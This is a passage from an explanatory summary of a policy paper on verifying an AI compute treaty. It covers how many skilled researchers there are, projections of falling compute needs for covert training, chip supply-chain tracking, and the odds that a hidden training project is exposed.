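For research that stays small, the paper focuses more on people than on chips. It estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer rewards for reporting secret work. If such research became a crime, the paper expects total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The figure would also be unreliable if AI systems took over most of the research, because a government can easily copy an AI system, and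 the system has no colleagues or relatives to interview.

### Falling compute needs

The next table extends the earlier calculation for 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed to take account of better algorithms. It shows how long they would take to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today, first if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year and then if it grows by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty:

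| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 50% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 10 weeks | 18 months |
| 5 | 8 days | 8 months |

This projection assumes a trend, and an evader would benefit only from methods they knew about or discovered themselves. Even at the slower rate, the task would become feasible for a single exempt cluster after about two and a half years, if Rahman is right that two years is the longest run worth attempting. Restrictions on research would delay this, but the treaty's limits on chips and training would eventually have to be lowered too.

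*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden sites would be the first measure to fail as those limits fell. Tracking new chips should remain practical for longer, because chip production depends on TSMC, three makers of high-speed memory, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If a verifier waited to count old chips until small clusters were dangerous, it would have to find those chips when searches were least likely to work.

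Covert work would still cost more than open work and take longer, and it would depend on people keeping quiet. If a group of small sites needs two years to train a model, and the chance that somebody exposes the project is 3% a month, the chance of exposure before training finishes is 52%. Doubling the number of sites could halve the time, but if it also doubled the number of people who knew, the total risk would stay about the same. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third, the original sites could finish in eight months, and the chance of exposure would fall to 22%.
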